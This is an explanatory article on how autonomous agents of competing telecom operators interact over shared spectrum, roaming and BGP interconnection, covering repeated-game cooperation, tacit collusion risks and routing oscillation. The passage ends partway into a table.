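# How autonomous agents of competing infrastructure operators interact over spectrum, roaming and interconnection

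## What rival operators share and what their agents decide

Network operators are firms, such as mobile carriers and internet providers, that run telecommunications infrastructure. They compete for customers but also depend on each other. Two mobile operators may transmit in the same radio band. A customer abroad makes calls over a foreign operator's masts, and a video call between customers of two internet providers has to cross a link between the two providers' networks. Operators share these bands, roaming arrangements and links, and each operator can degrade them or withhold them from the others.

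Operators now leave some decisions about these resources to agents, software that acts for one operator without a person approving each decision. When the agents of rival firms act on the same resource, each responds to what the others have just done, and nobody has designed how they behave together. As a result, customers may get less interference, higher prices, or a network that never stabilizes.

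### Bands, roaming and links

If two mobile operators in the same town transmit on the same channel at full power, they interfere with each other's signals. An exclusive licence prevents this, but regulators have also opened some bands to several operators at once. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026) gives the Citizens Broadband Radio Service at 3.5 GHz and the unlicensed part of the 6 GHz band as examples. An agent in such a band can choose the channel and the transmission power. Engineers use the term dynamic spectrum access for choosing channels moment by moment, according to who else is using them.

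Radio equipment makes decisions in nested loops that run at different speeds. The scheduler that allocates airtime to phones runs about every millisecond, and the controller above it runs every 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to *RAN Internals*, a textbook chapter on 5G networks. RCR Wireless News puts the upper limit for that middle loop at one second and describes a third loop above it for anything slower. A language model usually needs seconds to answer, so in practice it belongs in the slowest loop.

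Customers roam when they use another operator's network where their own has no coverage, and the home operator pays the host a wholesale rate. When a traveller from Madrid switches on her phone in Berlin, several German networks are in range. *Provisions for providing continuity of service*, a standard from the mobile standards body 3GPP, normally has the phone return to the network it last used. If that fails, the phone works down a ranking: the home network or its equivalents, networks the user has listed, networks the home operator has listed, other networks with a good signal in random order, and finally weaker ones. On a low-ranked host, it keeps searching for a higher-ranked one at an interval the home operator sets. For an ordinary phone, that interval is between 6 minutes and 8 hours, with a default of 60 minutes.

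Besides using the list, the home operator can reject the phone's registration on a host it does not prefer, so that the phone gives up and tries another. This practice is known as steering. The phone makes four attempts, 15 seconds apart, so the customer waits about a minute for each refused network, according to *Steering of Roaming Implementation Guidelines* (2022) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

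The choice of host can therefore change within minutes, but the price changes more slowly. According to *A first look at the IP eXchange Ecosystem* (Lutu, Perino and colleagues, 2020), two operators reach a commercial agreement directly or through an intermediary, both record what the roaming customers do, and the host bills the home operator once the two have compared records. European Union law also caps the wholesale rate for data, and the cap falls every year until it reaches €1 per gigabyte in 2027, as the Council of the EU notes. Below the cap, an agent could in principle quote new rates and re-rank partners far more often than people do. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, already collects data on the use of trading platforms in roaming.

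Interconnection is the link and the terms by which two operators exchange traffic. Two internet providers can join their networks over a private link or at an exchange point where many networks meet. Each then uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell the other which addresses it can reach, and applies its own preferences to the routes it receives. A provider can also discourage other networks from using a path by repeating its own network number in the announcement, which makes the path look longer. The private network that carries roaming data between some 800 mobile operators also uses BGP. Lutu and colleagues studied a routing table from it and found 1,331 routes from 131 networks padded in this way. Operators thus routinely steer traffic towards or away from a neighbour, and an agent could make such a change in minutes. Adding capacity takes longer because somebody usually has to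 order and install equipment, but software can also decide not to expand a full link.

### Three kinds of agent

Fixed-rule controllers are the oldest kind. Engineers write the rule in advance, and the software measures the network, compares the result with a target and adjusts the configuration until the two match. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* explains this process, which the industry calls a closed loop. The equipment that rejects a traveller's registration on a disfavoured host network follows such a rule.

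Reinforcement learners start without a rule for what to do and learn by trial and error which actions earn more reward. In Zai and Berry's simulated market, each agent stands for one operator. In every round it receives the recent choices of all the operators, picks a price (or, in another version, a number of customers to serve) and collects its revenue as the reward. It then updates its estimates of which choice earns the most. It has no description of customer demand and cannot see how its rivals decide. If such an agent ends up answering every price cut with one of its own, it has learned to do so without an engineer programming that response.

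Language-model agents work from instructions and data in ordinary language and can plan several steps ahead. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, written by Geelen for the operator, describes the RAN Guardian Agent, which is built on Google's Gemini models and has been live in Germany since November 2025. It is a chain of agents. The first searches public sources for coming events and estimates their size, the second checks whether nearby antennas can carry the crowd's traffic, and the third reallocates resources or changes settings, according to another company notice by Geelen.

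These differences affect how an investigator can find out why a price went up. The investigator can read a fixed rule, but with a learning agent it is better to force one agent to cut its price and record how the others respond. A language-model agent may explain its choice in writing, but the explanation may not give the actual cause.

### The same threat, for and against the customer

In a simple example with invented numbers, two operators share a band, and each week each chooses low or high power. If both choose low, each earns 3. If both choose high, interference cuts their earnings to 2 each. If only one chooses high, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each operator earns one unit more by choosing high, whatever its rival does, so both choose high, even though both would earn more if both chose low. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing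 its own choice alone.

But the two operators face each other again every week. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which today's choice can depend on what others did before. Suppose each operator keeps its power low as long as the other does, and switches to high power for good once the other breaks the pattern. An operator that breaks it (a deviation) gains one extra unit in the first week, but loses one unit in every later week because its rival also switches to high power (retaliation). An operator that cares enough about those later weeks will keep its power low. The firms do this without a contract or any messages between them, and the customers of both get a cleaner signal.

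The same numbers describe a pricing game if "low power" is relabelled "keep the price high" and "high power" is relabelled "undercut the rival". The same threat then keeps the price high. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high or supply low at customers' expense without any agreement between them (competition law gives "agreement" its own meaning). The collusion is enforced if the threat is what stops rivals from deviating. Prices can also stay high without a threat, because agents never discovered that a price cut would be profitable. Researchers often report how high a price is on a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly or cartel level.

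To judge two agents that cooperate and retaliate, one has to know what they are coordinating on. A useful measure is the delivered price in Zai and Berry's model, which is the fee a customer pays plus the cost of congestion. Agents that avoid each other's channels lower the congestion cost, while agents that hold prices up raise the fee. But a higher fee can also relieve congestion for the customers who stay, because it drives others away. In a version of the model with only newcomers on a shared band, total welfare, which counts the operators' revenue as well as the customers' gains, can even be higher under collusion, although customers still face a higher delivered price. An arrangement to stay on separate channels might also gradually become an arrangement to stay out of each other's towns.

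In roaming, operators have a written procedure for retaliation. Steering phones to another network burdens the host that loses the traffic, because rejected phones keep trying to connect. GSMA reports that a host in one border region handled on average about 121 authentication messages every 15 minutes without steering and about 6,883 with it. That was an extreme case; the equipment maker says signalling rises by 10 to 20% when steering is implemented well. Under GSMA's non-binding guidelines, the home operator should tell a host within two days whether it steers in this way. If the host suffers severe congestion, the two firms have three days to agree on a remedy. If they don't, the host may stop opening new roaming services for that operator until they do, but the existing contract stays in force. The procedure is slow and limited in scope, and it starts with an e-mail. Agents could complete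 the same steps in seconds, which would leave people no time to notice a mistake.

Oscillation is a different failure, in which agents repeatedly undo one another's adjustments. Suppose two agents find channel 5 busy and channel 9 quiet. Both move to 9, find it busy, and move back. An outsider who saw only a log of the moves could easily mistake this for retaliation. Engineers know the problem well inside single devices. For phones that switch between mobile networks and other kinds of radio system, 3GPP requires a mechanism against "ping-pong", such as a timer or a margin that a signal must exceed before the phone switches. Such a mechanism is harder to apply between rivals because neither firm can install a timer in the other's agent.

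### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence comes from several kinds of study with different gaps, and none covers rival agents, real money and a shared network together.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Whether a pattern of play can last among profit-seeking operators, and what threat it needs | Which of the many possible patterns real agents will reach |
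| Routing theory and measurement | Whether a set of routing preferences can settle, and how real routes behave | Why operators hold those preferences, since most contracts are private |
| Simulated learning agents | What a given algorithm learns in a known market, including its response to a forced deviation | Whether it would learn the same with real customers and changing demand |
| Radio experiments and contests | Whether independently built agents can share channels under realistic interference | How they would set prices |
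| Language-model experiments | What particular models do when researchers ask them to negotiate or earn profit | Whether other instructions or newer models would change the result |
| Deployed systems | Which decisions operators already leave to software | What would have happened without it |
| Past disputes | What motives and weapons operators have | Whether agents would use them in the same way |
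| Competition law | Which conduct authorities can act against | How often that conduct occurs |

Much of the research on prices uses simulations because researchers can rerun a simulated market with one agent changed, which nobody can do with a national mobile market.

### Agents inside single operators in 2026

Operators have so far used agents mainly on their own networks. Verizon, one of the largest American operators, made more than 70 million configuration changes through closed-loop automation in 2025, IT Brief UK reports. That figure covers automation in general, much of which may follow fixed rules. In a newer pilot, agents run around the clock, change configurations, reset equipment and open a ticket when they need a person. Verizon's *Architecting autonomy* puts the time to find and correct a fault at under two minutes, where engineers used to need hours. By mid-2026 the company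 was also applying language-model agents to planned configuration changes across a network of 60,000 sites, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI-RAN and Agentic AI get real*. In November, TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* reported that Verizon would deploy a radio controller from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson nationwide within the year. The controller hosts programs for the slow loop, which operates on timescales above a second.

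Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian triggered over 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season it checked 611 mobile sites near some 130 events. Geelen reports that only five reached peak load, and the agent adjusted those. The company planned to release the first production versions of a successor covering the whole network later in 2026. T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. AT&T has been more careful, with agents that propose fixes and wait for human approval, according to Converge Digest, so they do not meet the definition of an agent given above.

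Surveys differ on how far operators have automated their networks. The industry association TM Forum grades networks from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). Its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, published in March 2026, found 21% of respondents' companies at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year before. An Accenture study cited by Fierce Network found 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, and the IBM Institute for Business Value's 2025 survey found an average of 1.9. These are largely operators' own grades, and TM Forum has found its assessment tool too subjective. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), an executive at Blue Planet, which sells automation software and so has a stake, says one very large North American carrier privately puts itself between Levels 1 and 2.

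The low estimates fit the other accounts better. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that almost a third of respondents already use generative AI in network operations, but most are still planning to. Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) describes agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, with unsupervised action as the longer-term ambition. According to RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), the French operator Orange plans for agents to assist people first, then recommend actions, then act within set limits and finally coordinate work across the network.

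No agent in these deployments bargains with a rival's agent. Deutsche Telekom's successor system will use a protocol for communication between agents, but it will connect only the company's own agents. TM Forum's scale explicitly extends automation to partner firms' networks only at Level 5.

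## Game theory: when rivals can share a band without a contract

When two rival operators share a radio band, the interaction is simple enough to work out on paper, and game theorists did this long before anyone proposed putting agents in charge. Their models treat each operator as a player that chooses how to transmit solely to maximise its own revenue, so they also fairly describe an agent built to do the same.

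### One slot

*Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (Teng, Guo and Honig, 2014) models operators that share an unlicensed band in which a regulator caps the power per hertz. At the start of each time slot, which lasts between a few seconds and several minutes, every operator decides how much power to put on each frequency, up to the cap. The operators' masts stand in the same place, so each operator's signal reaches its rivals' customers as strongly as its own.

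If the operators interact for only one slot, each does best by transmitting at the power cap across the whole band, because extra power strengthens its own signal while the interference falls on other operators' customers. Everyone transmitting at the cap is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the one-slot game. Rivals cannot harm an operator more than this, since they have no power left to add.

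In this example, two operators each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, meaning the received signal is 15 times as strong as the background noise. Each operator's payoff is its data rate per hertz of the band, which Shannon's formula gives as log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference)). An operator alone on half the band gets ½ × log₂(16) = 2.00. If both use the whole band, each gets log₂(1 + 15/16) = 0.95. An operator that cheats on a split still gets 2.00 from its own half, plus 0.48 from its rival's half.

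| Payoff to an operator that... | if its rival keeps to its half | if its rival uses the whole band |
|---|---|---|
| keeps to its half | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| uses the whole band | 2.48 | 0.95 |

Using the whole band pays better in both columns, and yet both operators would prefer 2.00 to 0.95.

The size of the loss depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Below about 1.62, noise matters more than interference, and two operators do better by overlapping than by splitting the band. At a ratio of 1,000, splitting the band gives about five times the rate of full overlap, according to Grokop and Tse (2018), in *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks*. They also found that rivals sometimes leave part of the band unused without any agreement. In their model, each network has many links that interfere with one another, so switching them all on at once lowers the network's own rates. If one network is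 sufficiently denser than the other, it uses only part of the band, and where signals fade quickly with distance, both networks do. The bleak one-slot result therefore holds best for operators that keep their own transmitters from interfering with each other.

### Threats that hold a split together

*Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands* (Etkin, Parekh and Tse, 2007) had already shown that when the same systems interact repeatedly, they can sustain any feasible division that gives each of them more than full overlap does, provided they give future payoffs enough weight. The result rests on a general theorem by the economist James Friedman.

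As in the earlier example with high and low power, each operator cooperates until one of them deviates, then uses the whole band permanently. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy, and they call the retaliation "punishment". The threat is believable because once a rival is transmitting across the whole band, an operator's best reply is to do the same.

How much an operator cares about the future is its discount factor, the value it puts today on one unit of revenue in the next slot. In the example, a deviator gains 0.48 once and then loses 1.05 (the difference between 2.00 and 0.95) in every later slot. Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, give the general condition for such a trigger to work:

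discount factor ≥ (payoff from cheating − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cheating − payoff under punishment)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.48 / 1.52, or about 0.31. Cheating would be profitable only if an operator valued revenue a few minutes away at less than a third of the same revenue now. Few firms are that impatient, and Teng and colleagues expect the discount factor to be very close to 1.

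The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues. If both operators know which slot is the last, no threat works in that slot. Threats then fail in the slot before it too, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier slot. In theory, two operators whose permission to use a band ends on a fixed date are therefore less able to sustain cooperation than two who expect to be neighbours indefinitely.

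Permanent punishment is harsher than it needs to be. In a second strategy from Teng and colleagues, the operators use the whole band for T slots and then return to the split, and a deviation during those slots restarts the count. They choose the smallest T that satisfies

best possible one-slot payoff − payoff from the split < T × (payoff from the split − payoff under full overlap)

In the example, cheating gains an operator 0.48 and one punishment slot lowers its payoff by 1.05, so a single slot is enough to deter a patient operator. The published condition is stricter because it takes the best possible payoff to be 4.00, which is what an operator would earn if its rival stopped transmitting. That puts the bound on the gain at 2.00 and requires two slots. A shorter punishment requires slightly more patience. The discount factor must be at least 0.46 with one slot, 0.34 with two and 0.31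 with an endless punishment. The condition must also hold at every level of traffic. A busy operator gains more from extra spectrum than a quiet one, so the busiest moments tend to determine how long the punishment must last.

The theory does not determine how operators should split the band. In the example, any division that leaves each operator more than about 24% of the band beats full overlap for both, so a sufficiently patient pair could sustain it. Lopsided divisions are more fragile. An operator with 30% of the band earns 1.20, has more to gain by cheating and less to lose from punishment, and cooperates only if its discount factor is above about 0.73. Teng and colleagues assume that operators would negotiate the division beforehand, probably in a standards body, and that equipment would then follow it. "Without a contract" thus means that no court has to enforce the split, although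 someone still has to propose it.

### Retaliation that nobody earned

Now suppose that in every slot there is a 1% chance that the operators detect a deviation that never happened. Under permanent punishment, they cooperate for 100 slots on average and then never again. If a slot lasts a minute, cooperation usually ends within a few hours, even though neither operator deviated. With two-slot punishments, they spend about 2% of their time punishing, and the average payoff falls from 2.00 to 1.98. Teng and colleagues give this as the reason for making punishment temporary.

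Economists had met the same difficulty in cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), firms choose how much to produce and then see the market price, but they never see one another's output. A low price may mean that a firm secretly produced more or that demand was weak. The firms therefore tacitly agree on a trigger price. When the price falls below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a while and then go back to restricting output.

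Oddly, nobody cheats in the model's equilibrium. Every price war starts because demand happens to be low, and the firms know this. They fight anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices pass. When prices are a noisy signal of cheating, an effective threat requires some undeserved retaliation.

Radio engineers borrowed the idea almost unchanged. Hoang and colleagues describe one scheme, called cartel maintenance, in which each radio estimates the share of its transmissions that gets through. If the share drops below a threshold, the radios stop cooperating for a few rounds. Either a cheating neighbour or a patch of poor reception can trigger this.

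*Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) studies users who get only a yes-or-no warning when total interference seems too high, from a measuring station that is sometimes wrong. Xiao and van der Schaar point out that in older schemes such errors trigger spells of mutual jamming, which permanently reduce capacity. In their alternative, users take turns transmitting, and each uses past warnings to decide when to transmit, following a pattern designed so that no user gains by breaking it. The method wastes no slots on jamming and works even if users are not perfectly patient. It needs strong interference between the users, and a third party that measures the band and broadcasts the warning to all of them.

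Without that third party, each operator has only its own observations, which can differ from the other's. *Analysis of Channel Uncertainty in Trusted Wireless Services via Repeated Interactions* (2024) models a client and a service provider who both cooperate until they detect a betrayal, and resume once the other side behaves honestly again. A lost message looks like a betrayal. If the message meant to restore cooperation is also lost, the two can end up waiting for each other indefinitely. Someone who read only one side's log would see that the other had stopped cooperating, even though neither did anything wrong.

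Hoang and colleagues list some remedies for noise, including generosity, which means letting some apparent deviations pass, and contrition, which means not hitting back at retaliation that one's own mistake provoked. The example leaves a lot of room for generosity, because a very patient operator facing a one-slot punishment would still lose by cheating if its rival overlooked half of all deviations. Contrition is harder between firms because an agent has to find out that the mistake was its own.

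### Trading favours

A fixed split wastes capacity whenever one operator is busy and the other idle. Teng and colleagues therefore let operators lend spectrum. In each slot the operators report whether their traffic is high or low, and one with low traffic lends a fixed slice of its band to one with high traffic. A capped running balance prevents either operator from borrowing indefinitely. An operator could lie about its traffic without being caught, but an idle operator that claims to be busy uses up credit it will need more when it is actually busy. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the operators are patient enough. In a simulation with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, total revenue was 16% higher than with a fixed split and about five times as high as with full overlap.

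Competitors may not want to report their traffic at all. *Co-primary inter-operator spectrum sharing over a limited spectrum pool using repeated games* (Singh, Koufos and colleagues, 2015) presents a protocol that doesn't require them to. Two operators of small indoor cells each have one carrier (a block of spectrum, 20 MHz wide in the simulations) to themselves and share a pool of several more. By default, both use the entire pool. One operator can do the other a favour by temporarily vacating some of the pool's carriers so that the other can use them alone. After a period on the order of seconds, both return to the default.

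If the game is played only once, neither operator grants a favour. Each always asks for the whole pool, because asking has no downside and receiving a favour removes interference. Granting one lowers the granter's own data rates, and there is no later round in which the other operator could return the favour. The pool therefore stays fully overlapped.

When the game repeats, each operator applies two thresholds, one for asking its rival to vacate carriers and one for agreeing to vacate its own. It asks for the largest number of carriers for which its gain would exceed the asking threshold. If the rival asks in a round when the operator has not, the operator agrees if its loss from vacating the carriers would be below the granting threshold. It calculates both the gain and the loss using only its own data.

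A balance condition ties the two operators together. Over a long period, the average number of carriers that A receives must equal the average number that B receives:

Σ k × P(A asks for k) × P(B grants k) = Σ k × P(B asks for k) × P(A grants k)

Here k is the number of carriers and P is a probability. With a single carrier, if A asks in 20% of rounds and B would agree in half of those, A receives a favour in 10% of rounds and must grant B as many in return. If B becomes less willing to agree, A restores the balance by granting fewer favours too. This is the scheme's only retaliation, and it is much milder than jamming the whole band.

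Each operator chooses the thresholds that satisfy the balance and give the largest expected surplus of gains over losses. Singh and colleagues prove that the asking threshold in the solution is always above the granting threshold. Each operator therefore gains more from a favour it receives than it loses from one it grants, and since the two exchange equal numbers of favours, both come out ahead. In their simulations, the single-carrier thresholds started at 1.5 for asking and 1 for granting. With those thresholds, an operator gained at least 1.5 from each favour it received and lost at most 1 from each it granted, in the units by which the operators score their service.

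The simulated operators served the same 50 m by 50 m hall for 10,000 rounds. Operator A averaged 8 users and B averaged 2 for the first half, and then they swapped loads. With two carriers in the pool, A's mean user rate rose by about 28%. With four carriers, it rose by about 50%, and the 10th-percentile user rate more than doubled. When each operator averaged 5 users and the pool had four carriers, the gain was about 25%, because even equally loaded networks are rarely busy at the same time.

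These gains are measured against full overlap, the worst of the obvious alternatives. A plain fixed split is harder to beat, and the 16% from the lending scheme is probably a better guide to roughly how much favours would gain over it, although that figure comes from a different model.

Singh and colleagues found the full game too hard to solve, so they used threshold rules that seemed sensible. They prove that two operators who follow the rules do better than they would without coordination, but not that an operator could never do better still by breaking them, for instance by taking favours for a while and then ceasing to return them. An earlier version of the protocol, in *Repeated Games For Inter-operator Spectrum Sharing* (Singh, 2014), caps the favours that one side can owe at two or four, so a defector could gain only a few.

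### What the models take for granted

All these schemes require operators to be able to identify one another. *Coordination protocol for inter-operator spectrum sharing in co-primary 5G small cell networks* (Singh, Hailu and colleagues, 2015) assumes a fixed number of operators with public, lasting identities. This suits licensed mobile operators, who cannot easily disappear and return under another name, but it fits an open band much less well. There, a hotel's Wi-Fi or a newcomer's equipment may cause the interference, and the operators could end up punishing each other for it.

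Operators also have to see what their rivals transmit. Teng and colleagues suggest that they could use the reference signals of 4G cells, which carry the cell's identity. They prefer a clean split of the band partly because it is easier to check which frequencies a rival occupies than how much power it puts on each. Slow detection weakens the threat of punishment considerably. If it takes ten slots to notice a deviation in the two-operator example, the deviator collects 0.48 ten times, and the discount factor needed to deter it under permanent punishment rises from 0.31 to 0.89. That is still easy to meet when slots last a minute, but it would be harder if an operator needed weeks of customer complaints to notice a deviation.

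Newer antennas make it harder to check a rival's behaviour. *5 Shades of Cooperation* (2026) uses split bands as its baseline, but also considers operators that all use the whole band and shape their beams to reduce interference to one another's customers. In the variant it calls selfish, an operator suppresses interference towards a rival's customers half as strongly as towards its own. An operator that quietly suppressed a little less would still be using permitted frequencies, so a rival could not catch it by checking which frequencies it used. Shaping the beams also requires data about the radio channels to the rival's customers, the sort of information that favour trading was meant to keep private.

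Privacy is a further problem, because an operator that knows nothing about its rival's traffic cannot tell whether the rival refused a favour to cheat or out of genuine need. Singh and colleagues conclude in the protocol paper that cheating becomes ill-defined in this setting and that punishment may be of limited use. Keeping a balance of favours gets around this, because an operator can count the favours given and received without judging its rival's motives.

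Some users of a band, such as radio telescopes, cannot retaliate against interference because they only receive signals. Other systems also cannot detect them. Hellbourg (2026) argues in *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* that sharing with such users requires a credible way to identify who caused interference and an enforceable way to hold them accountable, perhaps with an identifying mark hidden in each transmission.

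The same holds in part for unequal operators. Etkin and colleagues prove that no threat can push a system below the rate it gets under full overlap. In one of their cases, a system with ten times its neighbour's power gets a rate of 2.53 under full overlap, compared with 3.46 if it had the band to itself. The neighbour gets 0.12 and can do little to threaten the stronger system. If the weak system's transmitter interferes strongly with the strong system's receiver, the strong system's rate under full overlap drops to 0.93, and the weak system's threat becomes effective. The strength of an operator's threat therefore depends on how much harm it can do, which need not match its size. Without an effective threat, one of two very unequal systems can lose up to half of its fair rate when the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

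Cheating is more tempting when more operators share the band, because each has a smaller share and can take more spectrum from the others. With the same signal-to-noise ratio and equal shares, permanent punishment deters cheating above a discount factor of 0.55 for four operators and 0.78 for ten. Patient operators would meet both thresholds. But in practice, punishment across the whole band harms the nine operators that complied as well as the one that cheated, and ten operators produce more false alarms than two.

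Favours help most when one operator is busy while the other is quiet, but they balance out only if the roles later reverse. An operator that is always the busier one soon owes as much as the rules allow and gets no more help. Singh and colleagues saw few favours when they simulated operators in separate rooms, with equal average loads and little interference. Almost all of the 45% gain in the median user rate came from simple mutual sharing within each round. Cooperation was possible in a single round because each operator owned its carriers and opened one only if the other did too. With unequal loads in one open hall, mutual sharing alone raised the median rate by 8%, and adding favours brought the gain to 23%.

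### The same threat over prices

This example can also be read as a pricing game, in which a discount factor above 0.31 keeps the price high. Having few firms that know each other and can see what the others do helps operators share a band well, but it also helps them collude. Prices are easier to observe than interference because a published tariff carries no noise, so a threat to punish price cuts may set off fewer false alarms than a threat to punish interference.

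A threat can also keep a competitor out. Teng and colleagues extend their model to operators that arrive one after another and have to invest before they can transmit. Suppose the investment is 0.90 per slot in the running example. A third operator would earn 1.33 if the first two made room for it, enough to cover its costs. But the incumbents threaten to use the whole band permanently if it enters, which would reduce its earnings to 0.57. It therefore stays out, and customers have two operators instead of three.

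*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) finds that firms colluding on price are often most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, because they can win more business immediately while the punishment comes later. A busy operator is tempted to take its rival's half of the band for much the same reason.

Experiments can test whether learning agents acquire such threats by themselves, but some researchers already propose to remove them. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) describes a penalty on an agent's reward that applies only when the agent behaves differently after a rival's deviation than it would have otherwise. In the paper's two-player model, this removes the retaliation that sustains collusion. The same penalty would also remove the threat of retaliation that keeps agents sharing a band in their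 own halves, so a regulator would have to know which decisions an agent makes before forbidding it to retaliate.

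## Internet routing: why independent controllers can oscillate

Internet routing may have no stable outcome, whereas operators that share a radio band always have one, even if it is the bad one in which everyone transmits across the whole band. Network operators can have preferences that no combination of routes satisfies, and their equipment then keeps changing routes although nothing has failed. Even when a good outcome exists, operators that react to the same traffic may repeatedly overshoot it.

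### How an operator chooses a route

Under the Border Gateway Protocol, routes spread from neighbour to neighbour. An operator receives several announcements for the same destination, picks one route, adds its own network number to the path and announces the route to whichever neighbours it chooses. It discards any path that already contains its own number.

*Combined Intra- and Inter-domain Traffic Engineering using Hot-Potato Aware Link Weights Optimization* (Balon and Leduc, 2008) lists the criteria for choosing a route in order. The first is local preference, a score that the operator gives each route as it sees fit and does not share with other operators. Path length matters only between routes with the same score. Later criteria include where the neighbour wants traffic to enter its network, and then the distance to the exit, so that the operator hands traffic over as soon as it can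 (hot-potato routing). An operator can therefore choose a longer route because it earns money on it, and its neighbours see only the route it picked.

### Three operators that never settle

*Neighbor-Specific BGP* (2009) describes a small network, known as Bad Gadget, in which routing never stabilizes. Operators A, B and C each have a direct link to the same destination and links to one another. A prefers sending its traffic over B's direct link to using its own, B prefers C's, and C prefers A's. Each ranks any longer detour below its own direct link.

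| Move | A's route | B's route | C's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | direct | direct |
| 1. A switches to B's link | via B | direct | direct |
| 2. B switches to C's link | via B, now too long | via C | direct |
| 3. A goes back to its own link | direct | via C | direct |
| 4. C switches to A's link | direct | via C, now too long | via A |
| 5. B goes back to its own link | direct | direct | via A |
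| 6. A switches to B's link | via B | direct | via A, now too long |
| 7. C goes back to its own link | via B | direct | direct |

Move 7 restores the position after move 1, so the same six moves repeat forever. A different order of moves would not help, because no position is stable. Suppose A stays on its direct link. C then goes through A, which leaves B on its own direct link, and A would rather go through B. Suppose instead that A stays on the route through B. B must then be using its direct link, which it does only if C is not using its own. But C leaves its direct link only to go through A's, and A is not using that link. Neither case can last, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in which each operator sticks to one route.

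Every move in the table improves the mover's own route, and none is meant to hurt or deter anyone. Customers still suffer, because a router delays, misorders or drops some traffic each time it switches routes, according to *Network-Destabilizing Attacks* (2012).

### Dispute wheels

The circle of preferences in this example is a case of what Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, call a dispute wheel. A wheel consists of operators arranged in a ring. Each has a route of its own to the destination (a spoke) and a path to the next operator in the ring (a piece of the rim). Each ranks the path along the rim followed by the next operator's spoke at least as high as its own spoke:

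rank of own spoke ≤ rank of (rim to the next operator + that operator's spoke)

Griffin and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the protocol, that routing without a dispute wheel has exactly one stable outcome and always reaches it. This remains true whichever links fail.

The condition is stricter than necessary, since some networks with a wheel do settle. One of their examples has a single stable outcome, but the routers can oscillate for any length of time before reaching it. Another is stable until one particular link fails, which turns it into Bad Gadget. Two operators could therefore run their agents side by side for months and first see oscillation when a link fails.

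Predicting whether routing will oscillate is difficult. Operators mostly keep their policies private, and even if every policy were known, deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently for all large networks. If every operator picks the shortest path, routing settles even when some of them pad their paths, a common practice that mobile operators use on the private network for roaming data. This result assumes that path lengths stay fixed, so it does not cover an agent that adds and removes padding in response to traffic.

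Routing can also oscillate when it has more than one stable outcome. Suppose two operators each prefer the other's direct link to their own. Routing is stable if A goes direct and B goes through A, or the other way round. But if both start on their direct links and switch at the same moment, each finds that the other has left its direct link, and both switch back. This can repeat for as long as they keep switching at the same time.

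Sami, Schapira and Zohar prove in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* that in any network with two stable outcomes, some timing of messages and decisions makes the routes oscillate forever. They colour each state of the network red if it can lead only to the first outcome, blue if only to the second, and purple if it can lead to either. The network starts in a purple state. From any purple state, all the messages and decisions can take place in some order that ends in a purple state. Since there are finitely many purple states, one must eventually recur, and the sequence can then repeat. The theorem does not establish how likely such timing is, and two real operators would probably break the required timing before long.

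### Rules that fit the business

Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford found rules that rule out dispute wheels and that most operators have commercial reasons to follow anyway. Sami and colleagues give three:

1. No operator is its own provider, directly or through a chain of others.
2. Operators prefer routes through customers (who pay them) to routes through peers (who exchange traffic with them for free), and both to routes through providers (whom they pay).
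3. Operators offer all their routes to customers, but offer peers and providers only the routes that lead to customers.

Bad Gadget cannot arise under these rules. Suppose the destination is a paying customer of all three operators. Since A's direct link leads to a customer, A may prefer its link to B only if B is also A's customer. Likewise, C must be B's customer, and A must be C's. A would then be its own provider, which the first rule forbids.

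Routing also settles quickly under the rules. Sami and colleagues measure time in phases. In each phase, every operator hears from all its neighbours and reconsiders its route at least once. If the longest chain of customers and providers has α links, routing settles within 2α + 2 phases. They estimate that the longest chain has around 5 links, so an internet of tens of thousands of networks would settle within about 12 phases.

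These rules limit an agent's choice of routes. An agent instructed to minimise delay will sometimes prefer a fast route through a peer to a slow one through a customer, which the second rule doesn't allow. *FixRoute* (2015) makes the general point that there is no particular reason why the settings that carry traffic best should also converge. Griffin and colleagues add that the rules may stop making business sense where one company owns several of the networks.

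### When agents chase the quieter link

All of this assumes that operators rank their routes in advance and keep the ranking fixed. An agent that ranks routes by how busy they are changes its ranking whenever traffic moves, including traffic it moved itself.

Suppose one link carries 100 units more traffic than another. In every round, each operator measures the gap and moves traffic equal to a fraction k of it to the quieter link. Moving one unit narrows the gap by two, because one link loses the unit and the other gains it. One operator alone therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − 2k each round, and two operators acting at the same time multiply it by 1 − 4k. A negative gap means the other link is now busier.

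| k | Gap with one operator | Gap with two operators |
|---|---|---|
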